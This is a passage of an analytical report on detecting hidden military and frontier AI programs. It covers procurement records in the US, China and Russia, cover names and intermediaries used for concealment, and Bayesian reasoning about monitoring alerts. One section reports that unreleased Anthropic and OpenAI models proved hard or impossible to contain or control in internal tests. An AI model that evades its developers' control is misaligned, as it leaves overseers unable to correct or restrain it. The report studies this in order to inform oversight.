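| Nvidia | 163 | General Dynamics Mission Systems, Iron Bow |
| Palantir | 26 | i3 Federal |
| Anduril | 0 | None |

Poulson called these awards subcontracts, though a small percentage of them merely mention the company. The awards show how widely the government uses the companies' products, but they are weak evidence about AI. Only 443 of Microsoft's awards were for cloud computing, and the search terms for the company included "windows licenses". A company with few such awards can still have close ties to the military. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, has none because it sells to the government directly.

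The Nvidia awards are the closest American equivalent of the PLA's server orders. Many were for the DGX, a compact supercomputer that developers use for AI, and the buyers included the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Department of Veterans Affairs. A DGX of that period held at most 16 processors, so a single one would suit experiments and small models better than frontier training.

The amounts in the database are less reliable than the names. The database listed the Pentagon's 2019 JEDI cloud contract with a guaranteed value of zero and a potential value of $10 billion. The contract actually guaranteed Microsoft $1 million, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2021. Because of such problems, Poulson ranked companies within each agency instead of adding up their contracts. Company names also needed more than 9,000 corrections. For example, when the contractor SAIC split in 2013, the new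 company took the old name and the old company became Leidos, so "SAIC" in a record can refer to either.

Tech Inquiry has continued this work. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, used Tech Inquiry's data to report awards of about $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, from 2018 to 2022. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, found that the older contract database had begun requiring a login to view other transaction agreements, including one with Microsoft for Army augmented-reality goggles worth up to $22.3 billion. The government restored anonymous access on January 28, 2025, but SAM.gov now requires users to sign in.

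### The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official announcements gave few details about the work. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, logistics and intelligence, and the prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

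Some details would not fit in a database entry. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Officials themselves disclosed more in September 2026, when they discussed moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early use of frontier models tuned for the military, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

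Tuning a finished model counts as adoption, and the contracts Biddle describes don't show that any of the companies was secretly training a more capable model for the Pentagon. They don't rule it out either, since many of the pages are heavily redacted. The documents also became public fourteen months after the first contracts were signed, which is a long delay because AI changes quickly.

### Russia before and after 2022

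Russian procurement records once gave outsiders a fair amount of detail about the military's software. Meduza (2018) used public documents to report that the Defense Ministry planned to spend 485 million rubles ($7.4 million) on equipment to monitor what cadets did online, and it named the product. That product was surveillance software rather than AI, and the public evidence on military AI from Russian tenders is far thinner than CSET's evidence for China. It can't be used to estimate how much AI the Russian army buys.

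The government had already begun to close these records. A 2017 decree let state companies hide some of their dealings as the United States prepared new sanctions (The Moscow Times, 2017). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government closed many more. The Finance Ministry classified current federal spending from May 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), and the government also closed customs statistics (The Moscow Times, 2026). OpenSanctions' *Registry Amnesia* (2025) describes how officials hid and falsified entries in the company register, which an analyst needs to find out who owns a supplier.

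Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sealing sanctioned Russian state companies procurement data skewed statistics* (2022) shows how such closures can mislead. Once sanctioned state companies could seal their purchases, even the Finance Ministry could no longer see all of them, and its statistics for the first half of 2022 showed a fall in procurement. Software comparing those months with an earlier baseline would have reported that the companies were buying less.

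Later changes made it harder to collect Russian procurement data on a large scale. The Insider reports that Russian agencies withdrew 385 open datasets in 2024, including some on procurement. It also quotes a manager at a tender-tracking company as saying that new limits on downloading from the procurement portal were meant to let the authorities "keep track of who collects what data".

Some purchases are still traceable. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported on an investigation into how KNIIRI, a Russian electronic-warfare institute under US sanctions, was buying Western measuring equipment through a company called Gradient. OpenSanctions has also published the pre-war company register alongside the current one, so an analyst can look up owners whom officials have since removed. The old register doesn't include companies founded after it was copied, and a secret project could easily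 use one of those.

One of the better-documented recent AI projects of Russia's security services became known through a leak. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026), in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, describe an AI assistant meant to help officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, search media reports and restricted databases together. The contractor never delivered a working system, but someone who saw only a tender might have thought the FSB had one.

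### Stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

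This is a borderline case of a hidden AI program. Outsiders knew that both companies were training new models, and a company's newest model is normally ahead of its products for a while. But they did not have a good idea of how large the gap between the new models and the products had become, or how badly the controls were working.

Published results gave the best clue to the gap between unreleased and public models. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. An analyst could give the same problems to the public models and see how many they solve. But a public model might fail only because the company had used far more computing power on its own attempt, and a later model might succeed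 because it had seen the published proof.

Job postings would have been less useful, because both companies recruit constantly and need the same engineers to train a model whether or not they ever sell it. A sudden search for specialists in containing AI systems might have been a sign of trouble, but a company that was just being careful would hire the same people.

Purchases of chips and data centers could have suggested that stronger models were coming, since more computing power usually produces better ones, but not how much stronger they would be. Mills names reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as one cause of the recent progress, and chip orders would not necessarily reveal an improvement in that method.

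The Axios account is strong evidence that the internal debate exists, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is. Mills gives no measurements. People who work together also share impressions, so the views of two dozen of them are not independent, and those who want training to stop may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company's reply disputed the main point. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

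The companies had also disclosed a good deal. Both had announced mathematical results from unreleased models and published estimates of how much of their research was done by AI. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A careful reader could have put much of the story together from these statements. But companies choose what to announce, and they have more reason to publicize a famous proof than a failed containment test. Outsiders depended on staff who were willing to talk for news of such failures, which is one reason for the interest in protecting whistleblowers.

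### Why open societies are easier to watch

Openness is not a single scale, but the three countries differ clearly in what they publish about military purchases:

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary military contracts | Published by law, after 90 days | Thousands of notices, under military rules | Access sharply reduced since 2022 |
| Main gaps | Classified contracts, intelligence budgets | Classified notices, major weapons | Sealed purchases, federal spending, customs data |
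| Where further detail has come from | Lawsuits, officials, company staff | Research papers, trade data | Leaks, old copies of registers |

The United States is the most open of the three overall, although a PLA request for an AI system can contain more technical detail than an American award record. None of these records cover purchases by private companies.

A monitor that counts public records will therefore tend to find more activity where more records are public. Suppose two countries each place 100 orders for large AI clusters, and the open one publishes 80 while the closed one publishes 10. An analyst who doesn't know these rates would conclude that the open country is eight times as active. If the closed country then doubled its orders to 200, the analyst would see 20 and still think that country was far behind.

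The analyst could correct the counts by dividing each one by the share of orders that the country publishes, but outsiders don't know that share for a closed country. The analyst could estimate it by taking clusters found by other means, such as satellite images, and checking how many also appear in a published tender. The estimate will probably be too high, because a government that lets a building be seen may also be less careful about the paperwork. Comparing a country's counts over time avoids the problem only while its publishing rules stay the same, and Russia's rules have changed.

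The same bias affects sources other than procurement records. An American reporter can call employees of an AI company, and an American court can order the Pentagon to release a contract. An engineer on a secret project in Russia or China who spoke to a foreign reporter would risk prison. Finding no sign of a program in such a country is therefore much weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in an open one.

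Monitoring can also make countries less open. In a separate report on Russian trade statistics, The Insider suggests that officials withhold customs data to protect suppliers of critical goods from new sanctions. If governments punish the companies they find in public records, other governments have a reason to stop publishing those records.

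## How easily do secrecy and cover stories defeat this monitoring?

A small project can escape this monitoring fairly easily, but one that needs thousands of people is much harder to hide. Nearly all the known cases of concealment failed sooner or later, but they probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, because secrets that held are still unknown. The known cases involved military research, chip purchases and the development of a chipmaking machine, and none was a secret frontier AI program.

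### Closing the records

China restricted foreign access to many of its records in 2023, a year after Russia closed much of its procurement data. beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* quotes The Wall Street Journal, which listed company registrations, patents, procurement documents and academic journals among the records foreigners were losing. China's internet regulator had told data providers in March to limit overseas access to sensitive information, according to BNN Bloomberg.

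China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic portal, holds an estimated 90 percent or more of the scholarly work published in China. Foreign users lost access to its theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data on April 1, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*. Losing the theses matters for tracking researchers because a thesis usually names a supervisor and may describe work that never reaches a journal. Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023), a Reuters story, reports that Qichacha and TianYanCha, databases that analysts use to find out who owns a company, had also been closed to users abroad for months.

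American research may have helped cause these limits. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote the Journal's account that the database restrictions began in earnest after reports based on public information alarmed senior Chinese officials. One subject of those reports was the PLA's semiconductor purchases, presumably a reference to CSET's 2022 count of 97 chips. The Journal mentioned CSET by name, and CSET confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March. Officials had other motives too, since President Xi was stressing national security and police were visiting foreign consultancies at about the same time. But if the Journal's account is right, analysts who publish a striking finding risk losing access to its source.

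The closure was far from complete. Researchers told The China Project that they had been able to continue their work (*Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, 2023). CSET's 9,000 PLA requests cover a period that falls mostly after the March 2023 instruction, and Reuters was still finding universities' chip contracts in 2026. In September 2025 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a request on its own website for security products, including three systems to prevent data leaks. The request listed operating systems and processors that the products had to support, so any reader could learn something about the network the university wanted to protect.

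The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, but the PLA may simply have cleared out old notices. Removing a request after the bidding closes hardly inconveniences the buyer, because the companies have already seen it, but it does little to stop an analyst who has saved a copy. Withholding requests from the start would work much better, but the PLA would lose the new suppliers it advertises to reach.

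Chinese security officials understand how outsiders use public information. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that scattered public details can reveal core secrets when collected and analyzed, Global Times reported. The warning was about people photographing exhibits at military and technology shows, but it applies equally to tenders and papers.

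刘勇, 张建業 and colleagues (2024), who edit the journal of China's Air Force Engineering University, warn in *智能化科技期刊防泄密系统建设及运用对策* that AI can efficiently extract secrets from journals. They propose software to check papers for leaks before publication. Another Chinese article, *情报视角下科技论文数据泄露风险的研判、规避与阻断*, calls for journals to warn authors and examine submissions more closely.

The journal *Systems Engineering and Electronics* already asks authors for a secrecy-review form stamped by the first author's institution, although authors without a review can upload a signed pledge instead. The form takes little effort, but it is better suited to catching a secret in the text than a revealing combination of ordinary details. Cheung learned about PLA research partly by looking at who employed and funded the authors. To prevent that, a reviewer would have to know what dozens of other papers had already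 disclosed.

### Cover names

The best-documented false identities belong to scientists the PLA sent to foreign universities. In *Picking flowers, making honey*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Joske (2018) estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. Most seem to have been open about where they worked, but Joske found two dozen new cases of scientists who hid their military employers, at least 17 of whom had traveled to Australia.

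Some Chinese military researchers named employers that did not exist. Researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University, which trains signals intelligence officers, listed their affiliation as the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute". Joske found more than 1,300 papers by authors who claimed to work there. Software that relied on the listed affiliation would have attributed all of these papers to a civilian institute.

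The cover failed because the university's researchers used it only for foreigners. One researcher's paper in a Chinese journal listed the university in Chinese and the invented institute in the English summary. Joske checked a sample of other authors who claimed to be from the institute and traced nearly all of them to the university. Software that compares the Chinese and English affiliations on each paper could find many such mismatches, if it can still get the Chinese text.

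A case in Norway shows that a simple cover can still work well. In January 2015 the government expelled a Chinese researcher and his supervisor because it believed their work could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Papers they wrote together listed the researcher's employer as the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". Joske later identified this as a cover name for the PLA Rocket Force Engineering University. According to the university's website, the researcher had won a 2014 award for a thesis on hypersonic aircraft.

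A court overturned both expulsions in September 2015, and the researcher's lawyer said there was no evidence that he had taken part in Chinese weapons research. The government later won an appeal in the supervisor's case, but the ruling mentioned neither the Xi'an institute nor the Rocket Force university. Norwegian intelligence may have known about the connection and kept it classified. The English name hid the connection from everyone else, although someone who read Chinese could find it on a public website.

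A cover name is easy to adopt, but once someone exposes it, analysts can trace the earlier papers that used it. Every old paper from the Zhengzhou institute can now be linked to a military university. The PLA also used its covers inconsistently. At a 2015 mapping conference in Sydney, nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists on the program claimed to be from another nonexistent institute in Zhengzhou, while most of the others named their real employers. Some of those who did so came from the same university as the nine. Scientists want credit at home for their work, which probably makes a perfectly consistent cover hard to maintain.

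The two dozen cases are about 1 percent of the scientists sent abroad, but the true share is probably higher because about half of the 2,500 went on shorter visits and mostly left few traces online. A cover that uses a real civilian institution is harder to detect than an invented one. Joske describes a man who had taught at a PLA language institute in Luoyang and later became a member of New Zealand's parliament. In his application for New Zealand residency, he named Luoyang University instead of the institute, so checking that the university existed would not have exposed the cover.

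Doing real business makes a front organization more believable, but it also leaves records. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on security threats, used public sources to examine the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application. It judged that the Ministry of State Security very likely leads the institute, and that the institute is likely a public front for one of the ministry's research arms. The institute and a subsidiary develop, import and sell technology, including equipment for investigating computers and phones.

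### Buying through someone else

Keeping a purchase out of public tenders hides it better than disguising it in one. An army can classify the notice, as Chinese buyers did with about half the statements of need in CSET's 2020 collection. China's intelligence service has also helped buyers of restricted chips.

The New York Times reported on November 21, 2026, that China's Ministry of State Security had been running a secret campaign for at least two years to get advanced chips past Western export controls. The reporters, Chris Buckley and Julian Barnes, interviewed serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, according to Faisal's *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (2026). The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) says a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips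 and gathered intelligence on the industry.

The campaign's aim was hardly secret. *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026) notes that Chen used a Communist Party journal in April to call for a deeper "anti-blockade" struggle. A careful reader of party journals could have learned that the ministry cared about foreign technology, but not which companies it was helping or how many chips they obtained.

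The same article quotes Joske, who now studies Chinese intelligence, as saying that the ministry is good at using commercial cover and sometimes does not tell people that they are working for it. This makes purchases harder to discover, because middlemen who do not know the real customer cannot reveal it, and nothing in their career records would connect them to the ministry.

Buyers can also leave the chips outside China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded by Alice Huang, who is Chinese, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies used some of this computing power through overseas data centers. Such an arrangement may involve no Chinese tender or shipment into China. American officials allege that Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence to spy on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder. China calls the allegations "pure fabrication".

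Public records were still useful once reporters had a name. On November 20 the Times used corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, to trace about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding. The money went through companies linked to Huang's family or business associates and paid for projects that included data centers with Nvidia chips. The Times also found extensive but mostly indirect links between these companies and PLA suppliers. The Hitavada points out that the research did not establish that the Chinese military had used the data centers.

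These accounts are evidence of a state effort to obtain restricted chips for Chinese companies, but they don't show that any of the companies was secretly training a frontier model. The campaign shows why counting chips in tenders is a poor way to estimate how many a hidden program might have, since a state can move large purchases into channels the count doesn't cover. Doing so takes an organization with a lot of money and foreign contacts, so an army laboratory could not easily do it alone.

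### Research that needs few chips

A researcher who is developing a new idea may need so few chips that there is no large purchase to hide. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the capacity of eight H100s. Barnett identified 36 innovations and used the original paper on each to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

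Some of the most important ideas needed far less than eight H100s. The following examples convert Barnett's hardware figures at about one H100 per 1,000 trillion operations a second:

| Innovation | Total operations | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central part of a transformer's calculations | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
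| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Suppose a secret team has eight H100s and uses 40 percent of their theoretical speed. It can perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so repeating all the published transformer experiments would take:

(4.0 × 10^19) / (3.2 × 10^15) = 12,500 seconds

Eight processors, which fit in one server, could do that computation in about three and a half hours. Even 10^21 operations, roughly the median for Barnett's innovations, would take them less than four days. Northwestern Polytechnical University's contracts for eight chips attracted attention because the university was on the Entity List, but an order of that size from an ordinary university or company would be unremarkable.

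Barnett counted only what researchers described in published papers, which leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so his totals are lower than what the researchers actually used. A new team could still need less than these totals, because a team with few chips could plan its experiments more carefully. Barnett also excluded closed models from companies such as OpenAI and covered only pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Work on other stages may need more or less.

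Barnett also counted each innovation once, whether it made training slightly cheaper or changed the whole field, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing power developers use in training. Eight chips might be enough to invent such a method but not to learn how valuable it is at the frontier.

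Building the frontier model itself takes far more chips. DeepSeek reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, 256 times as many as the team in the example has. Methods for connecting chips are also harder to develop undetected. ZeRO, for example, took very few computing operations, but its developers needed fast hardware equivalent to 50 H100s to test it.

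Small experiments may also become less typical. The hardware used for the innovations in Barnett's collection more than doubled in speed each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. This trend is not a reliable way to expose a secret team, because it describes well-equipped laboratories, where researchers tend to use more chips when they have more. A team that wanted to stay hidden could choose problems that need fewer.

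### How long did the lithography project stay secret?

China's secret project to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is a useful test of how long a large technical program can stay hidden. EUV machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is their only commercial maker, and it has never sold one to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. The project builds chipmaking equipment, so it isn't a hidden AI program, but it needed the same kinds of resources, including rare specialists and many suppliers.

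On December 17, 2025, Fanny Potkin of Reuters reported in *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype that nearly filled a factory floor, and that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) notes that they also used parts from older ASML machines.

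The project hid its people's identities more thoroughly than the PLA's scientists abroad hid theirs. Some recruits received identity cards with false names and were told to use aliases inside the laboratory, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The recruiters were also interested in recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, whose moves would have been hard to spot. Retired engineers have no new employer to list and aren't expected to publish, so software that tracks careers would record an ordinary retirement.

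The team finished the prototype in early 2025, so it stayed out of public view for roughly ten months. The work leading up to it had also been secret, probably for years. Foreign governments may have learned of it earlier without saying so.

The secrecy ended because people talked. Potkin attributes the account of the prototype to two people with knowledge of the project. China was already well known to want to make its own advanced chips, so analysts had good reason to look for an EUV project. But nobody is known to have found the prototype from papers, job postings or tenders before Reuters reported it.

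The disclosure still gave other governments at least two years to respond. According to Asia Times, the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for making chips was 2028, although people familiar with the project thought 2030 more realistic. A secret AI project might give governments much less time. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months, so a team that already had its chips and methods could complete several similar runs in ten months.

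### Is secrecy too expensive to sustain?

A common argument for this kind of monitoring is that evading it makes a project's work harder. A project that cannot advertise has fewer suppliers to choose from, and one that forbids publication will put off some scientists. Staff who cannot discuss their work may repeat one another's mistakes. Even if monitoring never finds the project, the precautions needed to avoid detection could slow it down.

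The rules that Chinese officials set for companies give some idea of the burden of secrecy. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security called for background checks and confidentiality training for staff in key positions, strict limits on access to data, and tighter control of outsourcing and subcontracting, according to Global Times. Each measure takes time, and limits on access are especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to look at one another's code and results to find out why an experiment failed.

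People also break security rules that get in their way. The PLA cut ties with China Far East International Tendering, which had handled purchases for its Strategic Support Force, the branch that then ran space and cyber operations. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*, the company had forwarded information by email and the messaging app WeChat, and stored confidential documents on unprotected computers. Even when the PLA moved a purchase out of public view, it still risked exposure because it had to trust a contractor with the documents.

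The lithography project is a mixed example. Despite the secrecy, it involved thousands of engineers in a network of companies and state institutes that Huawei coordinated, and the team built a prototype. ASML took nearly two decades to bring its own machines into commercial use, but that comparison can't show how much secrecy slowed the Chinese team, because copying a machine is easier than inventing it and nobody knows how fast the same people would have worked in the open.

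Size probably matters more than expense. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is:

1 − 0.999^n

If each person on a secret project independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86 percent for 2,000 people and about 1.5 percent for 15. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and most engineers on a large project know only their own part of it. But the calculation helps explain why a project that depends on thousands of people is hard to keep secret even if its paperwork is perfect.

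A secret frontier AI program that left most of its research to AI systems might need only a small team, which would make it much less likely that somebody talks. It would still need chips, probably thousands of them. A state with its own supply of chips and a secure building for them could therefore avoid many of the difficulties that the argument relies on. A company or a less wealthy state would have to buy or rent computing from a supplier, who might also reveal the project.

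## How much should an alert be believed?

An alert about a hidden AI program will usually be wrong, even if the software is accurate, because so few organizations have such a program. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is wrong from the base rate (the share of organizations that have a hidden program), the software's recall (the share of those organizations that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of innocent organizations that it flags).

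### From an alert to a probability

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alert is if a hidden program exists than if it does not.

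Suppose software monitors 10,000 organizations, of which 5 hide a program. It has a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so it flags 4 of the 5 and about 100 of the others. Only 4 of the 104 alerts are right, which is a precision of about 4 percent. The odds give the same answer:

(5 / 9,995) × (80% / 1%) ≈ 0.0005 × 80 = 0.04

An alert raises the probability that an organization is hiding a program from 0.05 percent to about 4 percent. That is still a very poor basis for an accusation, but the alert is useful because an analyst can read the files of 104 organizations much more easily than those of 10,000.

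These numbers are invented, and the base rate is the hardest to know. If 50 of the 10,000 organizations hid a program, about 29 percent of the alerts would be right. If only one did, fewer than 1 percent would be right. Two analysts who fully agree about the records can therefore still disagree about how likely an alert is to be right, because they assume different base rates.

A likelihood ratio of 80 is also optimistic. In the earlier Poisson example, a quiet quarter would have a ratio of only about 13 for a research group that had lost a third of its output to a secret project. The ratio may also fall over time. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise. If fake or worthless records raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, the software would flag about 500 innocent organizations,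 and its precision would fall below 1 percent.

### Two signals, or one mistake twice?

A second signal helps enormously if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first system reads tenders and a second, equally accurate one reads job postings. If both flag the same organization, the analyst multiplies by 80 again:

0.04 × 80 = 3.2

Odds of 3.2 correspond to a probability of about 76 percent. The probability is this high because the second system flags about three of the four real cases that the first system flagged, but only one of the 100 innocent organizations. However, recall is lower, because an analyst who waits for both alerts will catch only 64 percent of hidden programs.

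The calculation assumes that an innocent organization flagged by the first system is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the second. One mistaken identity can make this false. Imagine a company that sells school desks and has the same name as a supplier owned by an army institute. A business register confuses the two, and both databases copy the register. The tender database then lists the institute's processor orders under the desk company, and the job database does the same with the institute's recruitment. Both systems flag the company, and an analyst who treats the alerts as independent will think it probably has a secret AI program.

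The next table shows how quickly shared mistakes eliminate the gain, starting from the first system's 4 correct and 100 false alerts.

| Share of the first system's false alerts that the second repeats | Real programs flagged twice | Innocent organizations flagged twice | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 50 | 6% |
| 100% (both systems use the same data) | 4 | 100 | 4% |

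Even if the second system repeats only one in ten of the first system's false alerts, most of the benefit of using two systems is lost. Before multiplying, an analyst should trace each alert to its original document and check whether both alerts depend on the same document.

It also helps to combine sources that fail for different reasons. An error in a business register, for example, would not affect a power meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. It treats open-source information as a less robust supplement to these.

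### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Analysts can also get the likelihood ratio wrong by underestimating how well another explanation, innocent or not, fits the evidence. This happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when most US intelligence agencies misread a purchase of aluminum tubes.

In 2001 American intelligence knew that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes. The Algemeiner's *The Iraq War's Intelligence Fiasco 14 Years On* describes a deal through a Jordanian trading company and an Australian firm partly owned by the Chinese manufacturer. The CIA prompted the United States to ask Jordan to stop the first shipment, and Jordan seized it.

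The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In a document of June 14, 2001, quoted in Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, it said their dimensions matched the Zippe centrifuge, a publicly available design from the 1950s. A 2004 Senate Intelligence Committee report, excerpted by Leading to War, describes the dispute. The CIA held that the tubes had little use outside uranium enrichment and exceeded the requirements of any known conventional weapon, including 81-millimeter rockets. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were not consistent with use in a centrifuge.

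The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. In its 2002 dissent, reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, the bureau considered it "far more likely" that the tubes had another purpose, probably artillery rockets. Iraq had been trying since the 1980s to copy a rocket called the Medusa. According to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, leaked correspondence showed that the CIA knew the tubes matched it.

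The WMD Commission, an official inquiry chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had based their judgment about Iraq's nuclear program chiefly on the tubes, and that most of the agencies had been wrong about them. In the finding reproduced by OnTheIssues, the commission blamed a failure to do proper technical analysis informed by thorough knowledge of the relevant weapons technology. It called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to Arms Control Today.

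Bayes' rule helps locate the mistake. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq has restarted its nuclear program. If an order for the tubes is 20 times as likely from a centrifuge builder as from a rocket builder, the probability rises to 95 percent. If the tubes suit both equally well, the probability stays at 50 percent. If they suit rockets better, as the Energy Department believed, discovering the order should have made the analyst slightly less worried.

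The secrecy of the purchase was also weaker evidence of a centrifuge program than it seemed. The Iraqi buyer claimed the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon, according to a book passage in National Review. But UN sanctions barred Iraq from acquiring them for any purpose, so a rocket builder had as much reason to lie as a centrifuge builder. For the same reason, a front company's purchase of restricted chips is good evidence of an export violation but reveals little about what the chips are for.

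The agreement among several agencies on the centrifuge theory should not have counted for much either, because they were judging the same tubes and their conclusions were not independent signals.

Officials largely left out this disagreement when they spoke in public. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites a New York Times report that Rice already knew the government's foremost nuclear experts disagreed. President Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the centrifuge claim in early 2003. An alert about an AI program could lose its qualifications in the same way, so analysts should state the best alternative explanation beside the alert and say who believes it.

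### What does finding nothing mean?

Bayes' rule also applies when a search finds nothing. The likelihood ratio is then the chance of finding nothing if a program exists, divided by the chance of finding nothing if none exists.

Suppose an analyst has other reasons to think there is a 20 percent chance that a particular army institute is hiding a program. The analyst searches its papers, job postings and tenders and finds nothing unusual. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the new probability depends on how likely the search was to find a real program:

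| Chance that the search would have found a real program | Probability of a program after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% (the same as the false-alarm rate) | 20% |

Finding nothing is strong evidence against a hidden program at a careless institute, but it is no evidence if the institute uses the concealment methods described earlier and leaves no more traces than an innocent one would.

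The analyst usually does not know which kind of institute this is. Suppose the 20 percent chance of a program is divided equally between a careless program, which the search would find 80 percent of the time, and an expertly concealed one, which it would flag only 1 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the total probability of a program falls to about 13 percent, and five-sixths of that is the probability of an expertly concealed one. Searching the same records again would therefore help little, and the analyst would do better to look for satellite images or a human source.

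A source's coverage matters as much as the target's skill at hiding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, catalogs large AI data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the cataloged facilities house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85 percent are missing mostly for innocent reasons, so a suspected data center's absence from the catalog hardly changes the odds that it exists. Epoch AI looked only for facilities that were large and visible enough to verify, and a broader search would find more.

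### Too few cases to test on

Almost no hidden AI programs have been confirmed, so nobody knows what share of hidden programs detection software finds. The shortage of confirmed cases also makes the software hard to train, because it learns best from many labeled examples.

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than recall. Because nearly all organizations are innocent, the share that the software flags is close to its false-alarm rate, even if a few of those flagged do have hidden programs. Recall can't be estimated this way. Even if researchers had five confirmed hidden programs to test and the software caught four, the measured recall would be 80 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 99 percent because there are so few cases.

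The five programs would probably also be unrepresentative, since the best-hidden ones would still be unknown. Researchers could instead remove the names of open companies, such as DeepSeek, from old records and see whether the software still identified them as AI developers. This would be a useful minimum test, but those companies recruited and published openly.

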